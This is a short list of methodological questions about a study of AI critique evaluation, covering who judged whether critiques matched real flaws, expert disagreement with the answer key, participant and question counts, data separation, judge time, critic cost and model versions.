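- Who decided whether a critique matched the real flaw, and how often do experts disagree with the answer key?
- How many different people and questions took part, and did the researchers choose their best method on separate data?
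- How long did the judges take, what did the critic cost, and which versions of the models did the researchers use?
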